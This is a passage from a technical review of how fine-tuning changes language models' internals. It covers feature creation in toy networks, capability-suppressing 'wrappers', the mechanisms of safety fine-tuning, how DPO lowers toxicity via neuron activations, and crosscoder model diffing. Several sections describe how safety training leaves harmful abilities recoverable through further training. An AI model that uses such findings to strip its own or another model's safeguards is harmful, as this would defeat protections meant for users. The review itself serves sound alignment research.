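| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Small, with λ in between | Select and adjust a few old features | Uses some of the old features |
| Rich, independent of pretraining | Output layer dominant | Learn a few features, old or new | Uses only new features |
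| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Very large | Spread the work over all dimensions | None of these three |

The weights determine what the network tends to do, but whether that works depends on how much the tasks overlap and how good the pretraining was. If the network pretrained on too few examples to learn accurate features, a dominant output layer can help even when both tasks use the same features, because it lets fine-tuning correct them.

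To test the theory in a more realistic network, Anguita and colleagues pretrained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random choices of classes. As the theory predicts, shrinking the early layers relative to the last ones improved results on new images, and enlarging all the weights made them worse, although the ordering of individual settings was not always consistent. With the settings that should favour selective reuse, fine-tuning reduced the number of dimensions that the final layer's activations occupied, and nearly all the remaining dimensions were shared with the pretrained network, so fine-tuning had kept and sharpened part of the existing representation. But the two new classes came from the same dataset as the other 98, so the old features were likely to be enough.

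The theory's main limitation for studying whether fine-tuning creates representations is that every feature in a diagonal network is an input dimension, which exists before any training. A "new" feature is only one whose pathway had been switched off, so the network never has to construct a feature.

### Learning a new feature while keeping the old ones

In a network with nonlinear hidden units, a feature is a direction in the input that some unit has to find. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove that fine-tuning can find one that pretraining missed. Their inputs x are lists of d random numbers, and the correct answer for each is

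y = Σ max(0, wᵢ · x), summed over m + 1 directions wᵢ

They assume that pretraining has given the network m of these directions exactly. The remaining hidden unit has very small weights that point in a random direction. The features are perpendicular to one another, and in high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. A probe on the hidden layer would therefore find almost no trace of the missing feature, so this counts as creation under the working test adopted earlier.

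The training method updates the output weights much faster than the hidden ones, so the output weights are always optimal for the current features. Boursier and Flammarion show that each hidden unit's weight vector then keeps its length and only rotates, at a speed proportional to 1/length². A vector of length 0.01 turns 10,000 times as fast as one of length 1 under the same pull from the data. If the spare unit's weights are small enough, it reaches the missing direction before the old features move noticeably.

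Specifying a direction in d dimensions takes about d numbers, so one would hope to learn it from a number of examples proportional to d. That is what they prove, and the number does not depend on m. Learning all the features from scratch would take at least on the order of m times d examples. With high probability, the cosine of the angle between the spare unit and the missing feature satisfies

cos(angle) ≥ 1 − exp( −c(t − Cm) ) for training times t ≥ Cm

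where c and C are constants. After a delay proportional to the number of old features, the unit closes in on the new one exponentially fast.

During the delay, the spare unit receives only a weak signal, of order 1/m. Meanwhile, the output weights of the old features settle at values that partly compensate for the missing feature, and they return to their correct values only as the new feature forms. If training stopped early, the network would have done little more than reweight its old features, even though it would have created a new one by the end of the full run.

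The proof assumes that exactly one feature is missing, that the features are perpendicular, and that d is at least of order m². The dimension d must be this large because training can settle on wrong directions, and with too few dimensions a random starting point may lie too close to one of them. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that several spare units might relax this requirement, since only one would have to start in a good place, but they have not proved it. The assumption of perpendicular features mainly simplifies the mathematics. Experiments starting from an actually pretrained network gave results consistent with the theory.

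In another experiment, they dropped the perpendicularity and fine-tuned a network with 20 old features and 500 input dimensions on 4,000 examples, far fewer than one would want for learning all 10,500 weights in its hidden layer. The two-speed method learned the new feature and left the old ones almost intact. Full fine-tuning at a single learning rate fitted the training examples just as well but distorted the old features and did worse on new data. Retraining only the output layer preserved the old features but could not learn the new one. Penalizing the hidden weights' distance from their pretrained values also worked well.

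This proof shows that old features can all survive fine-tuning even when it creates a new one. A researcher who checked only the 20 old features would find them intact and might wrongly conclude that nothing had been created. The size of the update would not reveal the mistake, because the essential change in the hidden layer is to a single unit's weights and is therefore only rank-1.

### Wrappers around a known ability

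The wrapper idea comes from experiments with small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In 2023, Jain and colleagues built models with abilities they could specify exactly, to study what happens to an ability when fine-tuning appears to remove it. For some models, they used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer's weights. They trained others on strings of letters from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that repeatedly expand symbols into other symbols at random. Each string came with tokens specifying a task, such as counting how often a particular letter occurs.

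They counted a model as having an ability if a linear readout from some layer gave the correct answer. By this definition, a model can keep an ability that no longer shows in its output.

In the main experiment, the model was pretrained to count several letters, mainly *a*, and then fine-tuned to count *b*. The researchers planted a shortcut in some of the fine-tuning strings by making *b* occur exactly once more than *a*, so a model could count the *a*'s and add one. A fine-tuned model that does this computes g(f(x)), where f is the old ability to count *a*'s and g is the wrapper that adds one.

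Whether the model took the shortcut depended on pretraining. If b had been the letter to count in only 0.1% of the pretraining examples, the fine-tuned model did well only on test strings that contained the planted pattern. If b had been common in pretraining, the model learned to count it properly even when most of the fine-tuning strings allowed the shortcut. In both cases fine-tuning used whichever useful ability was most accessible, much as fine-tuning in Anguita and colleagues' theory favours features that carry a low penalty because of pretraining.

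Jain and colleagues searched for the neurons whose removal most improved performance on the old task, in order to locate the wrapper. In models that had learned the shortcut, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a, and accuracy on b fell correspondingly. Some recovery was to be expected because the search selected neurons for this effect, so the small number needed is more informative than the recovery itself. Linear probes also recovered the number of a's from the fine-tuned models about as well as from the pretrained one. The compiled models, whose attention patterns are easy to interpret, still attended to the a's in a string after learning to report the number of b's.

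The last test retrained the models to count a. If pretraining had covered b well, the old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. If it had not, and fine-tuning had relied on the shortcut, recovery took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model trained on b from the start needed 4,500 steps to count a perfectly, and did so only at the higher of two learning rates. Recovery within 1,000 steps is much faster than that, but 3,000 steps against 4,500 is rather weak evidence that the models had kept the ability through fine-tuning.

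Jain and colleagues repeated the test with models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, some with a plot twist. They fine-tuned the models in three ways to stop writing twists. Several of these models still put a twist in a third or more of their stories, so they reveal little about hidden abilities. The informative models are those whose rate fell to 12%, the same as in a control model that had never trained on stories with twists. The table shows how fast twists came back when the researchers retrained the models to write them.

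| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to avoid twists (two runs) | 12% | 44–56% | 69–81% | 75–81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

By this measure, the models' outputs were indistinguishable at the start, but the models with the earlier training relearned much faster.

The wrapper finding comes from fine-tuning at learning rates well below those of pretraining, which Jain and colleagues studied because they are common practice. In the counting experiments, the lower rate was a hundredth of the pretraining rate and the higher one a tenth. At the higher rate, when the old ability offered only a shortcut, probes recovered the number of a's less accurately. The compiled models also changed what they attended to when the rate was high and the data contained no shortcut. Fine-tuning at a higher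 learning rate can therefore alter the underlying ability. The researchers also built the shortcut into the data, so the experiments show that fine-tuning takes such a route when one is available, but not how often ordinary fine-tuning data provide one.

### What safety fine-tuning adds

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) designed a synthetic task that is closer to refusing a dangerous request than counting letters is. They started from the idea that whether a request is unsafe depends on its verb and object together. Designing a bicycle and explaining the history of bombs are both harmless, but designing a bomb is not.

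Each input in their artificial language combines "task tokens" with a string of text tokens. A task token stands for a fixed rule that replaces each symbol with another, like a simple cipher, and the text comes from a grammar with two broad families of strings. The researchers labelled some combinations of task and family as safe and the rest as unsafe. A small transformer learned the grammar and the rules, then learned to carry out instructions. In the safety stage, it learned to give a special null output on unsafe combinations and to keep following instructions on safe ones. For this stage, the researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and an "unlearning" method that also lowers the probability of the unsafe answer.

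After safety training, the model's activations on safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, especially in the deeper layers. The researchers measured this by subtracting each input's distance from the average safe activation from its distance from the average unsafe one. The gap between the two groups was wider after DPO and unlearning than after supervised fine-tuning. The unsafe cluster also came to lie mostly along one direction, whose singular value made up about 62% of the total, compared with 12% for the safe cluster.

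The cause turned out to be a small change in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a transformer that process each token position separately. Let W be the weight matrix of an MLP's first layer before safety training, and ΔW the change. For an incoming vector z, the new output is

(W + ΔW)z = Wz + ΔWz

ΔWz was close to zero on safe inputs and much larger on unsafe ones, so the model processed safe inputs almost as before. ΔW's output directions were also nearly perpendicular to W's, so on an unsafe input the layer produced a component that the old weights could hardly have produced. This component pushed the activations into a separate cluster. The researchers also ran ordinary instruction training for comparison, and it had much less of this effect.

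They tested the explanation by adding different amounts of ΔW. The clusters gradually separated as the amount increased from zero to the full ΔW. Adding more than the full amount made refusals more robust in the model trained with supervised fine-tuning, the weakest of the three methods, without harming its performance on safe inputs. Safety training also made the output less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs, which is consistent with a model that has learned to answer them all the same way.

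This goes further than the 2023 study by describing what a wrapper can consist of, namely a few directions that respond to a particular kind of input and an output that the rest of the network had not been using. Such a wrapper is recruitment if the model could already tell unsafe combinations from safe ones, and at least partly creation if it could not. The artificial language makes creation more likely than it would be in practice, because the small transformer followed every kind of instruction before the safety stage, and little in its training would have led it to group combinations by a label the researchers had made up. People write very differently about bombs and bicycles, so a language model trained on ordinary text has probably learned much of the distinction between unsafe and safe combinations in pretraining.

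Jain and colleagues ran similar analyses on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with 500 safe and unsafe instructions. The chat versions showed the same separation into clusters, and several of the other findings carried over. But they compared base models with finished chat models, which differ by all of Meta's fine-tuning, including the training to follow instructions, so the comparison isolates the effect of safety training less cleanly than the synthetic experiment does.

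### How the wrapper result has held up

Later research has broadly supported the view that pretrained abilities survive fine-tuning, and researchers have since found features for refusal in chat models. In late 2026, Barez and colleagues still described safety fine-tuning as often a suppressive wrapper, citing both of these studies. Further training can undo such a wrapper. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) likewise concludes that its method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them.

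*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a large-scale counterpart to the model that never trained on plot twists. Researchers filtered dangerous biological knowledge out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted training designed to instil that knowledge for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. As in the small experiments, an ability missing from pretraining was much harder to produce than one that fine-tuning had only suppressed.

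However, fine-tuning can produce more than wrappers. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), in a short review of earlier findings, lists two other outcomes: strengthening a circuit (a set of connected components that together perform a task) and bypassing an ability so that the model no longer uses it. Fine-tuning can also change the main circuit. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) fully fine-tuned Mistral 7B on four simple tasks and identified the circuits the model used afterwards. Circuits located in the original weights matched these less well than circuits based on a forecast of the fine-tuned weights. The forecast would have had little to improve on if fine-tuning only ever added a thin wrapper to an unchanged circuit. The result does not show that the new circuits contain new features, since old features in new connections could produce the same mismatch.

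### From constructed tasks to large models

A constructed task lets researchers control what a model knew beforehand. They can train one model with an ability and another without it, hide the ability in the first, and test whether their tools can distinguish the two. Nobody can do this with an existing large model, because its pretraining text runs to trillions of tokens. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) similarly argues for using synthetic tasks to compare network designs with few confounding factors. It also warns against shallow tasks, such as copying, that small and simple networks solve easily. Counting a letter is almost as shallow, and such a simple ability may be unusually easy to wrap in a dozen neurons.

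Boursier and Flammarion's proof shows that fine-tuning can create a feature from limited data, and the TinyStories models show that an ability can remain after it stops showing in a model's behavior. These constructed cases are enough to refute general claims that either is impossible, but they don't show how common such cases are in large models. That would depend on the overlap between old and new features, the scale of the weights and the learning rate. The learning rate is easy to look up, but there is no agreed way to measure the overlap in a language model.

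Jain and colleagues designed their 2023 experiments assuming that a large pretrained model is unlikely to lack abilities relevant to its fine-tuning task. That seems right when the task is to adopt a polite tone or refuse requests. It is less obvious for long training on difficult problems, where the pretraining data may not contain a useful method. Controlled studies of reinforcement learning address that case.

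More generally, findings from toy networks may not carry over in detail to language models. Barez and colleagues make this point about grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. Researchers have worked out exactly how this happens in modular arithmetic. But the standard experiments differ from language-model pretraining in dataset size and the number of passes over the data, among other things, and no one has shown that their quantitative conclusions apply to pretraining.

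Mechanisms in language models can also change while an ability stays the same. Barez and colleagues describe cases in which an algorithm moves to different components during training, and others in which a component's function changes. For example, some induction heads (attention heads that continue a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of it) later become heads that help the model infer a task from a few examples in the prompt. Researchers know which component of a compiled transformer performs the count, but in a language model they have to establish this both before and after fine-tuning, because a different component may now perform it.

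## How preference optimisation makes a model less toxic

Researchers have traced one effect of fine-tuning in real language models to individual neurons. After direct preference optimisation (DPO) on suitable examples, a model continues hostile prompts with insults far less often. According to the first detailed account, the model keeps the weights that produce toxic words but learns to avoid activating them. A later study found that those weights explain only a small part of the effect in most models.

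### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO as a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model. Each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

L = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

averaged over the examples. Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point. The first ratio measures how much likelier the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. As in reward training, β sets the price of moving away from the reference model.

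The DPO loss follows from the exponential reweighting formula for reward training. Solving this formula for the reward gives β log(π/π₀) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is σ of the difference between the answers' rewards. The shared term cancels, leaving the probability used in the DPO loss. Because the reward is expressed through the language model's own probabilities, the language model also serves as the reward model.

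Let β be 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the preferred answer then becomes twice as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the difference between the logarithms of the ratios is log 20, about 3.0, and the loss falls to 0.55. The loss depends only on this difference, so it can also fall when both answers become less likely, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

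Each training step raises the probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, with a weight that is larger when the model's implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model's output to degenerate. Like the reweighting formula, the loss does not specify how the network changes these probabilities.

### How an MLP layer adds to the output

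The studies of toxicity concentrate on a transformer's MLPs. An MLP takes in the current activation vector h and adds a sum of many small contributions to it, one from each neuron:

MLP(h) = Σ mᵢ vᵢ, with mᵢ = φ(kᵢ · h)

The key vector kᵢ determines which inputs activate neuron i, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. Its output, mᵢ, is the neuron's activation, which varies with the prompt. The value vector vᵢ consists of weights, so it is the same for every prompt. GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model from 2019, has 24 such layers with 4,096 neurons each.

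A neuron's value vector vᵢ can favour particular words. Each token w has a vector e_w, and a neuron with activation mᵢ adds mᵢ(e_w · vᵢ) directly to that token's score. If e_w · vᵢ is 3 for some insult and the activation is 0.5, the neuron adds 1.5 to the insult's score, which multiplies its odds by about 4.5. If the activation drops to 0.1, the factor is only 1.35, even though the value vector is unchanged.

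Activations can also be negative, because the functions used for φ in GPT-2 and many later models turn negative inputs into small negative outputs instead of zero. A neuron with a negative activation pushes h slightly away from its value vector.

### Toxic vectors that stay in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used this decomposition to study GPT-2 medium and Llama 2 7B. They trained a linear probe on the last layer's activations to separate toxic from non-toxic comments in a public dataset of 561,808. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then selected the 128 MLP value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Many of these promote a recognisable kind of abuse. For example, one promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and another promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".

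To test whether these vectors affect the toxicity of GPT-2's output, they gave the model 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit extremely toxic text and subtracted a single toxic vector from the last layer's activations. An automatic classifier's average toxicity score for the continuations fell from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the probe's direction instead lowered it to 0.245.

For DPO, Lee and colleagues built 24,576 preference pairs from Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's most likely one. They generated the rejected continuation by using the probe to push the model's activations towards toxicity. Training lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 and brought no further improvement after about 6,700 pairs. The trained model completed the prompt "You are such a piece of" with "work" instead of the original model's swear word.

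This set-up favours reweighting existing representations over creating new ones. GPT-2 would have given the preferred answers anyway, so it only had to learn to stop producing certain other text.

Lee and colleagues found that every set of parameters, including the toxic value vectors and their keys, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before training. But the toxic neurons activated less. In GPT-2, the vector h arriving at these neurons had shifted by a fairly consistent offset, which moved it out of the region where the keys activate the neurons.

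The offset came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of those changes pointed in the opposite direction to the offset. They still produced it because most neurons are inactive on any given prompt and therefore have slightly negative activations. Multiplying a value vector by a negative activation reverses the direction of its change.

DPO had a similar result in Llama 2 but produced it differently. Each of Llama 2's activations is the product of two factors, one of which acts as a gate. DPO reduced both factors for the toxic neurons, but the earlier layers did not show GPT-2's pattern of shifts. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are small and widely spread because training penalises departures from the reference model, and that fine-tuning without such a penalty may more easily produce a localised wrapper.

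Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, provide good evidence that DPO works through representations learned in pretraining. They trained several multilingual models on the same English preference pairs and tested them in 17 languages. For mGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3 8B it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%, though they trained under 2% of that model's parameters.

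In mGPT, 36 neurons that were active on the English prompts had toxic value vectors. Some of these vectors promoted words with related meanings in several languages, and the neurons also responded to toxic prompts in other languages. After the English-only training, their activations had fallen in all 17 languages. Toxicity tended to fall more in languages whose sentences mGPT represented similarly to their English translations (a correlation of 0.73). The English examples are unlikely to have taught the model what counts as an insult in Korean, so the training must have acted on something the languages already shared.

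Li and colleagues also cut average toxicity from 0.175 to 0.032 by lowering the activations of those 36 neurons by hand. Because they chose how far to lower the activations, the experiment shows that these neurons can control toxicity, but not that DPO lowers their activations far enough to account for its effect.

### Four groups of neurons

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, measured how much of DPO's effect the toxic neurons explain. They applied DPO with the same preference pairs to GPT-2 medium, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. They then used activation patching, setting chosen neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO. If toxic neurons explained the whole effect, patching them alone should reduce the original model's toxicity to about the trained model's level.

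Patching the 256 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to the probe reproduced only 23.9% of DPO's reduction in toxicity scores in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Neurons whose value vectors clearly favoured toxic words accounted for even less, from 19.7% in GPT-2 to 0.4% in Gemma. An earlier version of the work, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, attributed 31.8% of the reduction to deactivated toxic neurons, but it measured the reduction along the probe's direction rather than in the text the model produced.

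DPO slightly changed the activations of neurons throughout the MLPs. To add up the effects, Yang and colleagues calculated each neuron's projection on the toxicity direction, which is how far its contribution mᵢvᵢ extends along the probe. Between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less toxicity than before, and the rest contributed more.

The neurons whose contribution fell form four groups, based on the direction of their value vectors and whether their average activation before DPO was positive or negative. A neuron is toxic-aligned if its value vector points along the probe's direction and anti-toxic if it points against it. In a hypothetical example, each group has 1,000 neurons, with value vectors that extend 0.05 along or against the toxicity direction. There is also one strongly toxic neuron, whose value vector extends 2 along that direction. DPO changes the activation of each ordinary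 neuron by 0.01 and that of the strongly toxic one by 0.25.

| Neurons | Activation before → after | Total projection before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 toxic-aligned, positive | 0.20 → 0.19 | 10.0 → 9.5 |
| 1,000 toxic-aligned, negative | −0.05 → −0.06 | −2.5 → −3.0 |
| 1,000 anti-toxic, positive | 0.20 → 0.21 | −10.0 → −10.5 |
| 1,000 anti-toxic, negative | −0.05 → −0.04 | 2.5 → 2.0 |
| 1 strongly toxic | 1.50 → 1.25 | 3.0 → 2.5 |
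| All | | 3.0 → 0.5 |

The projection falls by 2.5 while every value vector stays fixed, and the strongly toxic neuron accounts for only a fifth of the fall. The example is simpler than a real network, where nearly as many neurons shift toward toxicity as away from it. If another 3,600 ordinary neurons each moved by 0.01 in the toxic direction, they would cancel 1.8 of the 2.0 that the four groups remove.

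In the three larger models, each group contains between 20% and 30% of the neurons whose contribution fell. The split in GPT-2 is less even, with 50.9% in the anti-toxic, negative group, 39.1% in the toxic-aligned, negative group, 6.9% in the toxic-aligned, positive group and 3.2% in the anti-toxic, positive group. These percentages only count neurons, so Yang and colleagues patched one group after another to measure the effect on toxicity. The next table converts their toxicity scores into percentages of the reduction that DPO achieved.

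| Groups patched so far | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-aligned, positive | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| … and anti-toxic, negative | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| … and toxic-aligned, negative | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| … and anti-toxic, positive | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

The steps do not measure each group's separate contribution, because the gain from patching a group may depend on which groups were patched before it. In Mistral, patching the whole toxic-aligned, positive group reduced toxicity less than patching only the 256 most toxic-aligned neurons, so the neurons' effects are not additive. The totals above 100% are easier to explain, since the patch leaves out all the neurons that DPO moved in the toxic direction. Patching only those neurons made all four models more toxic.

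The four groups are less informative than they may seem, because any neuron whose contribution fell must belong to one of them, whatever caused the change. With fixed value vectors, a contribution can fall only if a toxic-aligned neuron's activation drops or an anti-toxic neuron's activation rises, and in either case the activation before DPO was either positive or negative. The sizes of the groups are also close to what chance would produce. About half of Llama's neurons have negative activations, so if the value vectors are also split evenly between toxic and anti-toxic directions, random shifts would put about a quarter of the neurons in each group. In GPT-2, 87% of activations are negative, which explains why the two negative groups are so large.

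Yang and colleagues also found practically no correlation between how much a neuron's activation shifted and how closely its value vector aligned with the probe, and they describe the shifts as largely random. Selecting the helpful half of a set of random shifts would probably make a model less toxic too. The patching results therefore show that many small shifts can produce an effect as large as DPO's, but not that DPO works this way. Patching random shifts of the same size, sorted by the same rule, would help test whether it does. The evidence against the earlier explanation is firmer because it doesn't depend on this sorting.

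### Suppression, reweighting or recruitment

"Suppress" describes DPO's effect on only two of four groups of neurons. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is the product of its activation and its alignment with toxicity. Before DPO, toxic-aligned neurons with positive activations and anti-toxic neurons with negative activations pushed the model towards toxic words, and DPO weakened that push. The other two groups, toxic-aligned neurons with negative activations and anti-toxic neurons with positive ones, already pushed the model away from toxic words and did so more strongly after DPO.

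By this standard, "suppress" describes GPT-2 well, since weakening the pushes toward toxicity alone reproduced 98% of DPO's effect. It fits Gemma and Mistral fairly well, at 62% and 63%. In Llama, weakening those pushes reproduced only 12%, and most of the effect appeared once the patch also strengthened the pushes away from toxicity.

Both kinds of change are reweighting as defined earlier. The value vectors of the anti-toxic neurons already pointed away from toxicity before DPO, and a higher activation strengthens the effect they already had. The name "anti-toxic" may suggest too much. Yang and colleagues found that some of these vectors promote swear words when their signs are reversed, but it doesn't follow that the unreversed vectors promote polite words.

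DPO would involve recruitment if it had connected the model's recognition of hostile text to neurons which that recognition did not previously drive. The experiments give little sign of this. Yang and colleagues copied activations averaged over all the prompts, so their patch could not depend on the content of any one prompt, yet it reproduced at least most of the effect. GPT-2's offset also varied little between prompts. But all these prompts came from a set chosen to elicit toxic text. If the shift were much smaller on friendly prompts, something in the model would have to be detecting the difference, and recruitment would become a better explanation.

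Making a model less toxic does not seem to require new features. Yang and colleagues edited the pretrained models by raising or lowering the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, depending on how each neuron aligned with the probe. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did, without any fine-tuning, although the edited models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals somewhat less well. A variant without the probe worked nearly as well. Its toxicity direction was the difference between the average vectors of five toxic words and five friendly ones, such as "thanks" and "welcome". These edits used only what the pretrained models already contained, but DPO may also have formed new features, which neither study searched for.

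### What the probe counts as toxic

Each neuron's label depends on a single direction that a linear probe learned from one dataset of comments. The four models' probes were 91% to 96% accurate, but a classifier that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate on the portion Li and colleagues used for training, because 90% of those comments were non-toxic. Subtracting the probe's direction does make all four models less toxic, so the direction is related to toxicity. In Llama, however, the tokens most strongly associated with it include "en", "kommen" and "iyah" as well as swear words.

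Representing toxicity may also take more than one direction. Yang and colleagues extracted three from the 128 GPT-2 value vectors most aligned with toxicity, corresponding roughly to offensive curses, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of value vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one of these directions and away from it on another. After DPO, 74% of neurons contributed less along one direction and more along another. Neurons then no longer fit neatly into the four groups, and a neuron that counts as anti-toxic under the probe may well promote a particular kind of abuse.

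Lee and colleagues also used the probe to guide the writing of the rejected answers, so DPO trained the model against what the probe detects as toxic. Both studies measured toxicity with separate classifiers that scored only the text, which is a partial safeguard. These scores confirm that the models became less toxic, but not that the models themselves use the probe's direction.

### Other preferences and other models

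The largest models in these toxicity studies have 8 billion parameters, and avoiding abuse is an unusually simple preference. Later studies of broader preferences agree that much of the change is reweighting, but differ on how concentrated it is.

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small adapter that could affect a model only by turning its existing sparse features up or down. This was enough to optimise the preference objective effectively. The adapter relied disproportionately on style and formatting features rather than features for concepts such as honesty. Preference data can evidently reward good presentation as a stand-in for quality, and a model can respond by reweighting features it already has. Because the adapter could only reweight features, the experiment cannot show that ordinary DPO works the same way.

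*Alignment is Localized* (2025) comes closer to testing DPO itself. It reports copying activations from a DPO-trained Llama 3.2 1B into the base version, one layer at a time, on pairs of more and less helpful or harmless answers. The effect was concentrated in a few middle layers, and a small number of directions reproduced most of it. Raina (2025) likewise reports in *D-STEER* that a single direction dominates the change in the upper layers, and concludes that DPO teaches models "how to act aligned, not what to believe".

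Small shifts in many neurons can add up to a change along a few directions. In the worked example, changes in 4,001 neurons produce movement along one direction. The findings about layers are harder to reconcile. Yang and colleagues found that the reduction in toxicity generally grew towards the later layers, although they note that taking the probe from the last layer may have exaggerated this trend.

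*MetaSteer* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect a simple direction. For two candidate next tokens, with output vectors e₊ and e₋ and final activation vector h,

log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) = h · (e₊ − e₋)

so moving h along e₊ − e₋ makes the preferred token relatively likelier. But this holds for any model with an ordinary output layer, trained with DPO or not, and each pair of tokens has its own direction. For longer answers it applies exactly only where the two first diverge. Whether training on thousands of pairs settles on one shared direction is something only experiments can show.

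Results also vary between models. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six preference methods on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, using general preference data. All six methods preserved most of the models' original features. But after DPO, many shared features had rotated, and in Llama and Qwen a linear probe became worse at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. A model can therefore learn to favour the preferred answers while the distinction becomes harder to read from its activations.

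Sinha and colleagues caution that their measurements are not causal. Their starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so a feature that survived preference training may not date from pretraining. However, they trained only low-rank updates to the attention layers, which left every MLP value vector unchanged, so preference training could affect the MLP neurons only by changing how active they were.

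## Comparing features and circuits before and after fine-tuning

The toxicity studies did not search for new features. Such a search has to describe the base and fine-tuned models in the same terms, because a feature counts as new only if nothing in the base model matches it. Researchers call this comparison model diffing. A widely used tool for it is the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024. Taken at face value, crosscoder results seemed to show that chat training creates thousands of features.

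### One dictionary for two models

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. A crosscoder does this for two models at once. It takes in the activations that the base model and the chat model produce for the same text x and computes one set of strengths, fⱼ(x), nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds each model's activations from these shared strengths, using one direction, bⱼ, for the base model and another, cⱼ, for the chat model:

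h_base(x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) bⱼ

h_chat(x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) cⱼ

Researchers call the entries of the dictionary latents, a word that leaves open whether an entry matches a real feature of either model. Since both models share the strength, a difference in how much they use a latent has to appear in the lengths of its two decoder vectors, bⱼ and cⱼ. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, follow Lindsey and colleagues in comparing the lengths with

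Δⱼ = ½ · [ 1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖) ]

If the two vectors are equally long, Δ is 0.5. If the base model's vector has zero length, Δ is 1, which suggests that only the chat model has the feature. Minder and colleagues label latents with Δ between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, those above 0.9 as chat-only and those below 0.1 as base-only.

They repeated Anthropic's experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using activations from the middle of its 26 layers and a dictionary of 73,728 latents. The crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, but many made no sense when the researchers examined the texts that activated them.

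### Two ways to mistake an old feature for a new one

The trouble comes from the way the original crosscoder keeps its strengths sparse. On top of the reconstruction error, its loss contains an L1 penalty:

μ Σ fⱼ(x) · ( ‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖ )

This penalizes the length of every decoder vector, so the crosscoder can lower its loss by shrinking a short one to zero. Suppose a feature is present in both models, with size 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. Suppose also that the error is squared, the strength is 1 and μ is 0.4. A base vector of length b then adds (0.1 − b)² + 0.4b to the loss, which is smallest at b = 0. The chat vector settles at length 0.8. Δ is therefore exactly 1, even though the base model has the feature. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

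In the other artefact, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared feature into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. With decoder vectors of length 1, a shared latent of strength 1 adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two separate latents add (1 + 0) + (0 + 1), which is also 2, so the loss doesn't favor the shared latent. If the feature is sometimes active in only one of the models, an accurate description would need three latents, one for texts on which the feature is active in both models and one for each model alone. Splitting lets the crosscoder get the same loss with only two.

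To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. They take a supposedly chat-only latent and find the multiple β of its chat direction that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖ β fⱼ(x) cⱼ − h_base(x) ‖²

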